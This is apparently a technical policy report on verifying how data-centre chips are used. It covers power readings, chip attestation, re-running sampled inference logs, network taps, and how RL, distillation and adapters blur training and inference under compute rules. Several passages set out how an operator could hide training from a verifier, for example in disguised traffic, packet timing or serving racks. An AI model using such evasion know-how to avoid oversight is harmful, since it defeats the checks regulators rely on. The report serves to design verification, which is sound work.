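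*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculates how much hidden work an energy reading could rule out. The energy needed for each operation depends on the number format, the values being multiplied, where the chip stores them, and the chip's voltage. The verifier has to allow for declared work that uses a lot of energy, so an operator can do that work more efficiently and use the saved energy for hidden computing.

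Kimpson and colleagues used measurements on A100 chips to show that, in the worst case, an energy reading couldn't rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a faster number format than the declared work. The 116% figure is a cautious upper limit, but they also found a way to schedule work that hid at least 41%. Adding other restrictions, including re-running the declared work, reduced the upper limit to 5.9%.

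Even 5.9% is too much for the chip-hour accounts a verifier would need. Across a million H100s, the same percentage would amount to about 1.8 × 10^27 operations in a year, enough for 18 training runs of 10^26 FLOP.

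## Attested reports and re-running declared work

A verifier has to infer what a chip was doing from power readings and telemetry. A signed report from the chip would be more direct evidence, as would a log of its work that the verifier could check by re-running some of it. Data-centre chips already sign reports, but these cover the chip's identity and firmware, not whether it was used for training or inference. Re-running declared work suits inference particularly well, though researchers have tried it only in small tests.

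### How a chip signs a report

Attestation depends on a private key, a secret number that the manufacturer locks inside a protected part of the chip. A matching public key lets anyone check the chip's signature without being able to forge it.

To check an NVIDIA GPU, the verifier first sends it a fresh random number, which stops the operator from reusing an old report. The chip then computes a hash of its firmware and another of its driver software. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if any bit of the original changes. The chip signs the hashes together with the random number. The verifier checks that the signing key has a valid NVIDIA certificate, that the signature is genuine, and that the hashes match NVIDIA's reference values.

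NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists what the verifier learns from a chip's attested report, including the chip's unique identity and model, its driver and firmware versions, and whether secure start-up and debugging tools are switched on. An optional entry identifies the GPU's connections to NVLink switches, which could help an inspector confirm which chips share a fast network. The list does not include the type of work or the number of operations. The same driver runs both training and inference, so a chip could send an identical report while doing either. The newer Blackwell chips sign the same claims as the Hopper generation, according to NVIDIA's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example*.

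Manufacturers have since extended attestation to more devices. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* covers several network adapters and the latest NVLink switch. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* advertises confidential computing for a whole Vera Rubin rack of 72 GPUs. Confidential computing encrypts a job's data and isolates it from the machine's owner. AMD offers device-level attestation on its Helios racks, and Google gives each chip package in its Titanium security architecture a unique identity and the means to attest. These features would help a regulator keep a register of chips, but they don't show how an operator uses the chips.

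Attesting a whole rack is also harder than attesting one chip. In a June conference talk, NVIDIA engineers Nertney and Gilson (2026) described the challenge of treating dozens of GPUs, processors and switches as one trusted system. If the devices aren't treated as one system, an attacker might pass off one device's report as another's.

A verifier who accepts these reports has to trust NVIDIA to protect its keys and publish reference values honestly. NVIDIA also collects the internet address and unique identity of each GPU that its online attestation service checks. A foreign government might not want an American company to hold such a list of its chips.

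### Signing the serving software

Attestation is better evidence of inference when the measurement covers the whole serving program. If that program can only run a finished model, a signed hash of the program shows that the machine was set up for inference. Google and Apple have built similar systems to protect users' privacy.

Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes a service that runs Gemini models on TPUs. A server receives a secret key only after it passes attestation, and users' devices communicate only with servers that have the key. Administrators can't log in and run other code. Google publishes hashes of the server programs before they handle users' requests. The security company NCC Group (2025) spent 100 person-days reviewing the service but didn't review the underlying confidential-computing platform, which uses AMD processors. At launch, outside experts couldn't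 inspect the attestation evidence, but Google said it would allow this later.

Apple has gone further in letting outsiders check its system. *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes running Apple's models on NVIDIA GPUs in Google's data centres. Apple says it will publish all the programs for inspection, and it keeps a permanent ledger of the hardware. For components that could leak users' data, the software attestation relies on protected hardware from at least two independent vendors, so corrupting one vendor wouldn't be enough to defeat it.

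A regulator could adapt this by requiring a declared inference fleet to run only approved serving programs, with no code for a backward pass or optimizer. The regulator would have to review every update to these programs, which operators change often. It would also need a separate count of the operator's chips, because attestation covers only enrolled machines.

### Chips that could sign what they did

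O'Gara and colleagues propose chips that would report how much computing a job used, what training techniques it involved, and how the cluster was connected. They would need components such as a secure meter, a counter that can only go up, and protection against tampering. Training and inference both add to a chip's FLOP total, so a signed total wouldn't be enough to tell them apart. The chip would also have to sign a record of the type of work, and the verifier would have to add up the totals for all the chips in a run.

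*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* compares three ways to build the meter. The cheapest would adapt counters that H100s already have for operations and network traffic, but these are meant for debugging, and an operator can access them through the firmware. Another design would spread about 10,000 small security circuits across the chip, using less than 1% of an H100's transistors. Each circuit would deduct completed work from a licensed allowance.

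The most ambitious design is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, which Petrie, Aarne and colleagues set out for the British research agency ARIA in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025). A tamper-proof enclosure would hold the AI chip and a small supervising processor. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) explains that this processor would monitor every instruction and data transfer, and could prove, without revealing the code, that the chip had stayed within agreed limits. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) adds that the parties could update the checks as rules changed. But all the chip's traffic would pass through the supervising processor, and nobody has published a measurement of how much this would slow the chip.

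On-chip metering had no working prototype in April 2026. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop it, plus four years to deploy it widely. If work started now, most chips would have metering between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that older chips would keep running for years with few or no guarantees, though engineers might be able to add some functions to them.

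### Repeating a sample of declared work

Re-running works with existing chips. For each request, the operator records the model version, the prompt, the reply, and the random seed used to choose among likely tokens. It hashes each record and gives the verifier the hashes immediately. The verifier later picks some hashes at random, and the operator must produce the original records. A trusted machine then runs the declared model on those prompts and compares the results with the recorded replies. The operator can't alter a record after learning that the verifier has picked it, because the altered version wouldn't match its hash.

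Serving is easy to check this way because the model's weights don't change. The machine can test any request separately, using one copy of the model. Because the reply is already known, the machine can also work faster than the original server, processing the prompt and reply together, as in prefill, instead of generating one token at a time. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) puts the throughput gain at three to five times.

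Repeating training takes far more resources than repeating inference. The weights change at every step, so the verifier needs the run's saved state from just before the step it wants to check, which may take up terabytes. Each step is also large. One step in training Llama 3.1 405B covered about 16 million tokens and took as much arithmetic as serving 8,000 requests of 6,000 tokens each.

The verifier needs to check surprisingly few requests. If a fraction p of the records is false, the chance that n random checks find at least one is:

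**1 − (1 − p)^n**

Checking 300 records at random gives a 95% chance of finding a false one if 1% are false, but it takes 3,000 checks if only 0.1% are. These numbers don't depend on the size of the fleet. Suppose an operator with a million H100s used 0.8% of the chips' time over a year for a training run of 10^26 FLOP, and invented requests to account for that time. If the verifier sampled records in proportion to the chip time claimed for them, about 370 checks would give a 95% chance of exposing the fraud.

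*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) estimates that re-running 3,200 requests a day to a model that uses 100 billion weights per token would occupy about three ordinary server processors, or perhaps 30 if they had to emulate a GPU's arithmetic exactly.

A matching reply doesn't show how long the work took, so the verifier also has to time the same work on similar chips to catch an operator that overstates its chip-hours.

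### Rounding errors

Re-running the same request doesn't always produce the same reply. Chips round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order depends on the type of chip, the software, and how many requests the chip is processing together. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which one model gave 80 different replies to the same prompt in 1,000 attempts, even though it always chose the token it rated most likely. A dishonest operator could blame rounding for a mismatch it caused itself.

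Karvonen and colleagues deal with this by measuring how far the replies differ. When the verifier used the operator's random seed, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. For the others, the method measures how much higher the verifier's copy of the model scored a different token. Averaged over 300 tokens, this score almost perfectly separated honest serving from serving with weights compressed to four bits. An operator could use that kind of compression to serve users with less hardware and train on the rest. Smaller changes, such as compressing the key-value cache, took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. The tests covered three models with 8 to 30 billion weights. For the largest, a mixture-of-experts model, the method reliably detected the smallest changes on matching hardware, but they were hard to detect when the verifier had to allow for differences between A100 and H200 chips.

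Cankaya argues that verifiers can demand an exact match instead. Repeated runs on the same type of chip gave bit-for-bit identical results when the software, weights, division of the model among chips and batch size (the number of requests in each batch) stayed the same. Only the batch size normally changes from moment to moment, so the operator would have to log one extra number per step. Cankaya also wrote a program that imitates GPU rounding on an ordinary processor. In one test on part of a four-billion-weight model, all 71 million intermediate values matched the GPU's.

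Some compressed models, however, use operations that add numbers in an unpredictable order, and one of them, Kimi-K2-Thinking, gave different results each time. Cankaya's program doesn't yet imitate mixture-of-experts models, although repeated runs of several such models on GPUs did match. Training software often uses unpredictable operations in the backward pass. Developers can replace them, and some already do to make training more stable, but Cankaya tested only inference.

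### Undeclared work on the same chips

An operator could serve every declared request correctly and still train on the same chips. All its records would be true, so even re-running every declared request would not reveal the training.

If the operator adds undeclared requests to a batch, the larger batch may change the rounding in the declared replies, which can expose the extra work. But this effect disappeared in Cankaya's prefill tests once prompts exceeded about 4,000 tokens, and some newer software, including DeepSeek's, removes it altogether. A separate training job that ran between batches wouldn't affect the replies. Combining re-runs with power measurements helps, but Kimpson and colleagues still couldn't rule out hidden work equal to 5.9% of a machine's capacity.

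The verifier could also check whether the chips' memory holds undeclared data. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a MIRI working paper (Cankaya), describes a verifier that fills a pod's memory with random data and asks for samples of it under a time limit. A chip that had kept other data in that space couldn't answer correctly in time. Filling the memory would also erase a hidden run's progress unless the operator had saved it elsewhere. Filling the chips' working memory would interrupt serving for tens of minutes, and filling the pod's solid-state drives would take hours.

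### Recording everything that enters and leaves

The working paper's main defence is the network tap, a device that copies the traffic on a link. The verifier would install taps around pods of perhaps a few hundred accelerators and make sure no other connection led in or out. Each tap would hash the traffic and send the verifier only the hashes, while the operator stored the traffic itself. The operator would see a copy of everything the tap sent and could recompute the hashes to confirm that the tap wasn't leaking secrets.

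When the verifier picks a hash, the operator supplies the matching traffic to an auditing room inside its own building. Machines there reassemble the requests and re-run them. Cankaya aims to explain almost all the data leaving a pod by re-running what went in. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) develops a tap design for the same purpose, but leaves undeclared chips located elsewhere to other methods.

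Taps are well suited to finding frontier training, because a large run can't stay inside one small pod. At 40% utilisation, a pod of 256 H100s would take about 31 years to perform 10^26 FLOP. The operator would have to use many pods, and the weight updates passing between them would cross the taps.

Suppose each pod sends 96 megabytes of replies a second, Cankaya's estimate for 256 chips, and the operator replaces 1% of them with disguised training data. Sending a compressed 20-gigabyte update for a trillion-weight model would take nearly six hours, and 300 random checks would have a 95% chance of catching the fraud. If the operator replaced only 0.1%, each update would take two and a half days to send, and inspectors would need 3,000 checks for the same chance of catching it.

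Operators could also hide data in the timing of packets or in unused parts of their headers. According to Cankaya in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, a device called an active warden would remove most of this hidden data, leaving perhaps 100 bits a second. At that rate, sending a 20-gigabyte update would take about 50 years. The 100-bit figure is a rough estimate that nobody has tested on real data-centre traffic.

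The cost of taps depends on where they go. Cankaya's April 2026 research note estimates that tapping a 200,000-GPU site's outside connections would take about $885,000 of equipment, or about 0.01% of the site's cost, even with 100 times the expected traffic. Taps between the chips and their storage would cost 0.3–0.5% of the site's cost, and taps on the optical links between chips would cost 0.2–1.5%.

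Those inner links are also where most of the unsolved engineering lies:

- Splitting an optical signal weakens it, and engineers don't yet know whether enough light would remain on the fastest links.
- Many racks use copper cables inside, which a simple optical splitter can't tap. Reading them would require help from the manufacturers and at least a year's preparation.
- A Google TPU pod can hold more than 9,000 chips, so an entire frontier run might finish without crossing a tap placed between pods.
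- Confidential computing may encrypt traffic with keys that even the operator can't extract, which would leave the auditing room with nothing it could read.

Nobody has published a pilot of the whole system. The research note lists an inference-only demonstration as future work, and the active warden exists only as a prototype that a single party has to trust. The closest hardware result is Amodo's test, in which a network processor hashed less than half the traffic of a 400 Gbit/s link. Stock exchanges already use taps on links of similar speed, but those taps don't have to withstand a hostile government.

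### Protecting weights and users' data

An audit by re-running exposes the operator's most valuable secrets, because the auditing machine has to hold the model's weights and real users' prompts. Cankaya would therefore keep at least three separate sets of machines in the auditing room, one trusted by the operator, one by the verifier and one by a third party. All the sets would run the same check, and a result could leave the room only if their results matched. That result would be little more than a pass or a list of suspicious hashes. A malicious machine could still leak one bit at a time through deliberate faults, so the parties would agree on a maximum number of faults.

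The verifier could use ordinary GPUs for the heavy computing without trusting them. A small, simple device would send them the prompts but withhold the operator's claimed results, so the GPUs couldn't copy those results to fake a match.

Zero-knowledge proofs might eventually replace the auditing room. They let an operator prove mathematically that it ran a computation correctly without showing the weights or the prompts, but they are still slow. In one test that the working paper cites, an A100 took 803 seconds to prove one forward pass over 2,048 tokens by a model with 13 billion weights. At that rate, 3,000 checks would occupy one chip for 28 days. A state could easily afford enough chips for this, but frontier models are much larger, and the proofs don't yet reproduce GPU rounding exactly.

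Keeping prompts for an audit also conflicts with the privacy systems that companies now sell. Google's Private AI Compute discards users' data when the session ends, so an auditor would have no prompts to re-run. An operator would have to either exempt such services from sampling and rely on signed software for them, or weaken its privacy promise to users.

### Trusted chips or the verifier's own equipment

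| Method | Access the verifier needs | Secrets exposed | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed firmware reports | A response from each chip | Chip identities and fleet size | In use |
| Signed serving software | The programs and their updates | Serving code | In use for privacy, not for regulation |
| Signed FLOP totals and workload types | New or modified chips | Little beyond the totals, if the hardware is secure | No working prototype |
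| Re-running sampled requests | Logs, seeds and an auditing machine | Weights and prompts, inside the auditing machine | Laboratory tests |
| Network taps with re-running | Equipment and inspectors in the building | Weights and prompts, inside the auditing room | Components exist; no pilot |

Trusted chips are attractive because they could check their own workloads. If each chip signed a report of its workload type, the check would cover traffic inside copper-wired racks and wouldn't require guards, stored prompts or an auditing room. For an inference fleet, an automatic monthly report might also replace most inspections.

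Cankaya thinks rival states should put little effort into this approach. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer could make a malicious change to a chip that would be hard to find even with an electron microscope. Nuclear arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple devices. A review that Cankaya quotes found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities in an electronic system". With taps and separate auditing machines, each side has to trust only its own electronics and simple optical parts that both can inspect. The equipment would also work with chips already in use, and Cankaya wants to be able to deploy it within weeks or months.

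That timetable looks optimistic for a system that nobody has assembled. The system would also rely on physical security instead of trust in the chips. Inspectors would have to find every hidden cable and radio around thousands of pods, and the operator would have to let a rival's machines process its weights.

The better choice probably depends on who is checking. A domestic regulator can punish false statements and usually has little reason to suspect the chip manufacturer, so it could start with signed serving software and a few hundred re-runs a month. Two rival governments can't rely on either country's chip makers, so taps are the more promising option for them, even though the engineering is unfinished. If both approaches go ahead, their designers will have to agree on who holds the encryption keys, because a tap can't read a chip's encrypted traffic without them.

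## Workloads that combine training and inference

Re-running a sample of requests can confirm that chips ran the model their operator declared, but it can't show where the outputs went. Some go to users, and developers also feed a great deal of model output back into training, so a chip that only runs inference may still be part of a training run.

### How reinforcement learning divides the work

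Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model on its own attempts at a task. The model receives a batch of problems, such as bugs to fix, and makes several attempts, called rollouts, at each one. Tests or a second model score the attempts. The training software then changes the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely, copies the new weights to the chips that generate attempts, and starts the next step.

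Generating attempts is ordinary inference, with prefill, decode and fixed weights. Only the update involves a backward pass and an optimizer.

The chips that update a model's weights and the chips that generate its training attempts can be on different continents. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Cursor, which makes programming software, trained a coding model with 1.04 trillion weights. One group of chips updated the weights, while a partner company, Fireworks AI, generated attempts on clusters in the United States and Europe. After every step, the updating chips uploaded the changes in the weights to ordinary cloud storage and each generating cluster downloaded them, so the generating clusters needed no direct link to the training cluster. RL changes the weights so little at each step that the compressed changes came to a few gigabytes, compared with about two terabytes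 for the whole model at two bytes per weight. The generating clusters sent back the text of the attempts and a record of which experts had processed each token.

Generation usually takes most of the chip time. The system in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) processed more than 80 million attempts over twelve jobs, using up to 8,576 GPUs for inference and 1,920 for updates, which puts 82% of the chips on generation. A survey, *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), cites earlier measurements in which generation took roughly 70%, 85% and over 90% of the time per step. The share rises with longer attempts. In *History Rhymes* (2025), it was 84–91% when attempts could run to 16,000 tokens, and over 95% at 32,000 or more. But *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) reports a short first stage in which updating the larger of two models took longer than generating,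 before generation rose to 87% of the time in the main stage.

Generation accounts for a much smaller share of the arithmetic than of the running time. Producing a token takes one forward pass and training on it takes the equivalent of three, so if the system trains on every token once, generation is a quarter of the operations. It takes a larger share of the time because chips mostly wait for memory during decode, and because those that finish early may sit idle until the longest attempts end. In one measurement in *History Rhymes*, the first GPU to finish was idle for about 76% of the generation phase.

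Reinforcement learning (RL) also needs chips to score the model's attempts. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) reports spending extra compute on AI graders that judge more than whether code passes its tests. Wilhelm (2026), in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, proposes dividing every RL budget into generation, updates and scoring. Compute totals reported under legal rules may already include all three. *Thomson* (2026), which reports training compute under the EU's guidelines, includes 32 B200 chips used only to score attempts.

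### RL's share of training

The leading labs rarely say how much of their training compute goes to RL. The closest figure for a large model comes from Cursor, which reports on its *Composer* page that 85% of the compute behind Composer 2.5 went into its own additional training and RL, on top of the open-weight model Kimi K2.5. That figure includes some further pre-training (learning to predict text), and a company that starts from someone else's model will naturally have a high share.

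*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) calculates how best to divide a fixed compute budget between pretraining and RL. The best share for RL rose from about 20% for a model with 50 million weights to 28% for one with 680 million. Frontier models are more than a thousand times larger, so this is weak evidence about them. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, report that the labs are concentrating on scaling up RL, but their account doesn't establish RL's share either. Any share from a quarter to a large majority seems possible.

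RL's share of chip-hours is larger than its share of FLOP. Denain and Wu assume that RL achieves 5–20% utilisation, well below pre-training. If RL ran at half the utilisation of pre-training and used a quarter of their combined FLOP, it would take 40% of the chip-hours.

### Borrowing the serving fleet

Some methods of sharing chips between training and inference use the inference fleet directly. *ROSE* (2026) describes a system that borrows serving GPUs to generate attempts when reinforcement learning (RL) needs more capacity. The serving GPUs may be in a different data centre, connected by links of 10–200 Gbit/s. Fireworks AI similarly advertises production inference capacity that serving and RL can share.

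Some systems run training and inference on the same chips. *KAT-Coder-V2 Technical Report* (2026) describes GPUs that generate a batch of attempts, switch to the training software to update the model, and then switch back. *CTRL* (2026) keeps the inference and training programs running on each GPU at the same time.

Cursor also trains on its customers' sessions. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a cycle of about five hours that collects billions of tokens from people using the current model, converts their reactions into scores, updates all the weights, tests the result and releases it. The same chips serve paying users and generate training data at the same time, so no measurement of those chips could separate the two purposes.

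### Synthetic data and distillation

Synthetic data is model-generated text used to train another model. Serving chips generate it, the developer filters and stores it, and a training cluster may read it months later. The cluster sends no weights back to the chips that generated the data. A verifier who inspected those chips would find only inference, because the work becomes part of training only if the developer decides to train on the data, and the developer may not have decided yet.

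*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that its developers used standard post-training methods and put nearly all their effort into generated tasks and practice environments. They attribute essentially all of the improvement from post-training to the scale and quality of this material.

Distillation trains a "student" model to imitate a "teacher", which can belong to someone else. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax had extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude for this purpose. Anthropic's serving fleet therefore did some of the computation used to train a competitor's model, without Anthropic's consent. At 5,000 tokens per exchange and two bytes per token, the exchanges would total 130 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop.

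A newer workload, on-policy distillation, resembles RL. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training separate expert models in fields such as mathematics and coding, then using this method to combine them into one student model. The student writes its own answers, and the experts run forward passes over them to calculate which tokens they would have rated more likely. The student then updates its weights to match the experts more closely, so only the student's chips are doing training.

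Distillation creates a way around a limit on the size of a training run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* relays a scenario in which a developer trains a teacher model above the limit, never releases it, and sells a student model trained below the limit. Targeted coverage of hardware deals with this better than a rule about released models, because training the teacher requires a large cluster whether or not anyone uses it afterward.

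### Small adapters

Fine-tuning can also leave the original weights unchanged and train a small set of extra ones, called an adapter. The most common method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), adds two thin strips of weights beside each large block. For a block of 8,192 by 8,192, two strips 32 weights wide together contain 0.8% as many weights as the block.

The chips still run the whole model forward and backward, but they skip the gradients for the frozen weights, which saves about a third of the arithmetic. The savings in memory and network traffic are far greater. A trillion-weight model's two-terabyte gradient exchange would shrink to about 16 gigabytes, which a 1 Gbit/s link could carry in two minutes. The optimizer state also shrinks, so training becomes much easier on a machine that can serve the model.

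Adapter training was among the hardest disguises to detect with either telemetry or current probes. Sarbakysh and Moskvin list it, along with RL, as a method that may escape bandwidth caps, and they leave the question to later work.

*SIA* (2026) illustrates how routine it has become to combine training and inference. An AI agent improves a 120-billion-parameter model either by rewriting the software around it or by starting reinforcement learning on an adapter. When it chooses reinforcement learning, a commercial platform generates the attempts, scores them and updates the adapter in one managed process.

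*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that fine-tuning typically uses less than 1% of the compute used in pre-training, and so would be too widespread for regulators to track. For a model the size of Grok 4, though, 1% is 5 × 10^24 FLOP, or nearly five months on 1,000 H100s at 40% utilisation. A regulator could look for jobs of that size, but not for the thousands of smaller jobs companies run to adapt a model to their own documents.

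### Research experiments

Experiments take up much of a lab's computing. Many are training in the strict sense, with gradients and weight updates, but they use far fewer chips than a final run. Before training Composer 2, for example, Cursor trained a 30-billion-parameter model with three amounts of computing to check that further pre-training would make the later RL more effective.

Evaluation is part of the same work but uses only inference. When Cursor tested a version of Composer 2 during training, its software automatically moved GPUs to a temporary serving group and sent them the weights.

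An inference fleet could host many experiments even if its racks had no fast links between them. A single rack can match Covenant-72B's training compute in under three months, so a thousand racks could each test a different idea without exchanging any gradients. No single experiment would come near 10^26 FLOP, but a developer could learn from them how to get more from a final run of permitted size. An exemption for such racks would leave this research unchecked. That omission is serious if the rule is meant to slow progress, but minor if it is meant only to identify the largest models.

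### An RL run on serving machines

Suppose an operator runs RL on 140 racks of 72 GB200 chips, about the size of the Beam system. It uses 119 racks (85%) to generate attempts and 21 to update the weights. All are ordinary serving racks, with 25 Gbit/s of bandwidth out of the rack per chip. The model uses 32 billion of its trillion weights for each token, and each step takes five minutes. With the updating racks at 40% utilisation, the run performs about 10^25 FLOP in 60 days.

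| Method | Generating racks | Updating racks |
|---|---|---|
| Network definition | Inference | Inference, unless the threshold is very low |
| Bandwidth cap | Little effect at 1 Gbit/s, severe at 1 Mbit/s | Slower, by an amount that depends on compression |
| Scheduler log | A service with many copies | A small training job, if labelled honestly |
| Current probe | Inference | Training |
| Re-running requests | Genuine inference, with weights that keep changing | No result without saved training states |

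**Network definition.** The two US definitions required 10^20 operations per second. All 140 racks together reach a quarter of that in 16-bit arithmetic, so the run would fall outside both definitions even on a single fast network. MIRI's definition covers every rack but doesn't separate training from inference. A limit on bandwidth per chip would also fail, because each updating rack can hold a full copy of the model, and the copies exchange gradients once every five minutes instead of every few seconds. At 25 Gbit/s per chip, the exchange takes about 17 seconds, less than 6% of the step. Isolated serving racks are therefore much better suited to RL than to pre-training.

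If the weight changes come to 5 gigabytes per step, a generating rack would need 40 seconds to receive them under Lucid Computing's 1 Gbit/s bandwidth cap, 83 minutes under Sarbakysh and Moskvin's 1 MB/s cap, and 11 hours under Scher and Thiergart's 1 Mbit/s cap. After 11 hours the weights would be more than 130 steps out of date, and RL is less reliable when it trains on attempts by an old version of the model. The operator could instead take fewer, larger steps. On a five-hour cycle like Cursor's, sending 5 gigabytes would require only about 2.2 Mbit/s.

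Traffic in the other direction may reveal more. Each generating rack would produce about 66,000 tokens a second, or 0.13 MB/s of text. Composer 2's trainers also received a record of which experts the model chose for each token. For a model that picks eight of 384 experts in each of 60 layers, this record adds about 540 bytes per token, bringing the total to 36 MB/s. That would fit within the 1 Gbit/s cap but exceed the 1 MB/s cap, though an operator could omit the record and accept noisier training. Sarbakysh and Moskvin's proposal to load models through a trusted server would be a stronger obstacle because the server would have to approve new weights at every step.

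In the scheduler log, the generating racks would appear as independent copies of a model, much as a chatbot service would. If the verifier accepted them as inference, the operator would have to disguise only the updating racks, which use 2.2 million chip-hours in 60 days, or 0.15% of a million-chip fleet's time. Matching the start and end times of the two jobs might connect them, but newer designs make this less reliable. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026) describes keeping each agent's unfinished attempt outside the GPU pool, so it survives when the scheduler stops the GPU job. Billing records would be more useful, since the generating racks would produce about 680 billion tokens a day that no customer had paid for.

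A current probe would correctly show inference on 85% of the chips. If the operator rotated both jobs among all the racks, the probe would show training on every chip part of the time. A building's power meter might show a slower cycle, because power falls while the last long attempts finish. Separate pools working continuously would remove most of that cycle. Kimpson and colleagues' five-minute windows are too short to show a cycle of five minutes or more.

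If an audit re-ran a sample of RL attempts, every one would match, because the chips really did run the declared model on the declared prompt. But the operator would have to declare 288 versions of the weights a day and supply the right one for each check. Composer 2's generating chips switched to new weights partway through an attempt, so the log would also have to record when each switch happened. Rapidly changing weights would be a strong sign of RL, if the audit reports the changes rather than only counting mismatches. They wouldn't identify every case, because Cursor's customers may also receive several new versions in a day.

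### Does the line still mark what matters?

One argument for keeping the focus on large pre-training runs is that RL, distillation and adapters all start from a pre-trained model, and a better starting model gives better results. Cursor's experiment with a 30-billion-weight model supports this, because the versions that predicted text more accurately after further pre-training also scored higher after the same RL. Pre-training is also the stage that most needs a large, tightly connected cluster. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes a post by McGrew arguing that pre-training "isn't dead" and will matter more once the easy gains from reasoning run out.

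Critics reply that much of the recent improvement came later in the process. *Evidence that recent AI gains are mostly from inference* argues that the growth of pre-training stalled and that, since late 2024, developers have instead scaled up RL and the computing a model uses on each answer. Composer 2, for example, started from a model that scored 36.0 on Cursor's own coding benchmark and 47.3 on the public Terminal-Bench. After Cursor's training, it scored 61.3 and 61.7. Cursor did some further pre-training, but it downloaded the starting model, so a regulator watching for a new frontier-scale pre-training run at Cursor would have found none.

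Ansari, who wrote both of the 2026 feasibility taxonomies, sides with the critics. In the hardware taxonomy, Ansari warns that telling training from inference depends on their computing patterns staying distinct. The inference taxonomy gives an illustrative example in which a model trained with 10^24 FLOP matches one trained with 10^26 by sampling many answers or reasoning for longer. Ansari concludes that training thresholds are still a useful first screen for capable models but can't govern what happens after training.

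On longer thinking, defenders can fairly reply that an operator using a hundred times as much computing per answer gets a hundredth as many answers from the same chips. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* adds that RL lets models do some tasks that no amount of extra thinking would have made possible, so changes to the weights still matter. But the article also argues that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls quickly, which supports the critics. A fleet too small for a dangerous task this year might be large enough next year without new chips. An operator running a few thousand research agents may also care little about the cost per answer.

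Regulators could at least measure how long models reason before answering. Ansari found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon's cloud service already count reasoning tokens separately for billing, or pass on such counts. The counts come from the operators themselves and cover customers' requests, but not necessarily a lab's internal use.

Watching pre-training is most useful for identifying who can build a new frontier model from scratch. It is much less useful for assessing an operator that already has strong weights, whether its own or downloaded, because the operator can improve them considerably with RL, and most of the chips used for that RL will be running inference.

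## Designing a rule that covers training clusters fully and inference fleets lightly

A regulator that mainly targets large pre-training runs still has to decide how strictly to regulate chips used only to serve users.

There are four main options. Full coverage applies the same duties to every advanced chip. A cluster threshold applies those duties only to clusters above a set size and network speed. Tiered coverage applies them to training clusters and requires operators to declare their inference fleets, which the verifier caps or samples. Exemption with notice exempts inference fleets until an operator gives notice that it wants to convert one to training.

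| Design | What the operator files | What the verifier checks | When it would notice a change of use | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full coverage | A register of all chips and a log of all their work | Logs, meters and re-runs at every site | Minutes to days, with live meters | Highest; audits reach ordinary serving |
| Cluster threshold | Cluster sizes and network plans, perhaps quarterly | Chip counts, switches and cables | At the next inspection, if the network has changed | Low, except for serving halls with fast networks |
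| Tiered coverage | Full logs for clusters; a list of inference pods, their links and uses | Everything in clusters; caps or random samples elsewhere | At once if someone lifts a cap; days to weeks by sampling | Moderate; caps reduce flexibility |
| Exemption with notice | A list of exempt halls and a notice before each large conversion | The notice, then the converted hall | In advance if the operator is honest, otherwise perhaps never | Lowest |

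Full coverage takes the most work to verify because the verifier has to examine ordinary serving as closely as training. MIRI's draft treaty comes close to full coverage, since a single modern rack meets its definition of a cluster. A cluster threshold takes less work, but an operator that builds one fast network for both training and inference would have full duties even in halls that never train a model. Under tiered coverage, that operator could accept caps on the pods that serve users around the clock and leave the others uncapped but open to random checks.

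### Notice before a conversion

The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes an arrangement that regulators could adapt for exempt fleets. A developer would notify its government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the chip provider would check that notice before granting access. For an inference fleet, the notice would need to list the halls, the number of chips, the start date and the planned size of the run.

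The operator would have to file the notice before converting an inference fleet to training. If 100,000 H100s were doing a 29-day training run of 10^26 FLOP, a notice filed a week after the run began would come when it was about a quarter finished.

Some operators move servers from inference to training every night, and filing a notice each time would be impractical. A rule could instead count the chip-hours an operator converts to training and require notice before the total reaches, say, seven million in a year, about a tenth of what 10^26 FLOP takes on H100s. If DeepSeek had moved all 2,224 chips of its peak serving fleet to training for eight hours every night, it would have used 6.5 million chip-hours in a year and would not have had to file. A million-chip fleet with the same daily pattern of serving demand would have about 4.4 million spare chip-hours a day, so if it used them all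 for training, it would reach the limit on the second day.

### What each kind of operator could get away with

An honest operator would comply with any of the four designs, so the best one for it is the cheapest. The cheapest is exemption with notice, backed by scheduling records and an occasional chip count.

Exemption with notice is weak against an operator that conceals training from its own regulator, because it relies on self-reporting. The regulator would have to depend on an employee speaking up or a cloud provider's records contradicting the operator's. A cluster threshold is somewhat better, but the operator could split training across several halls that each fall below it, unless the regulator counts linked halls together.

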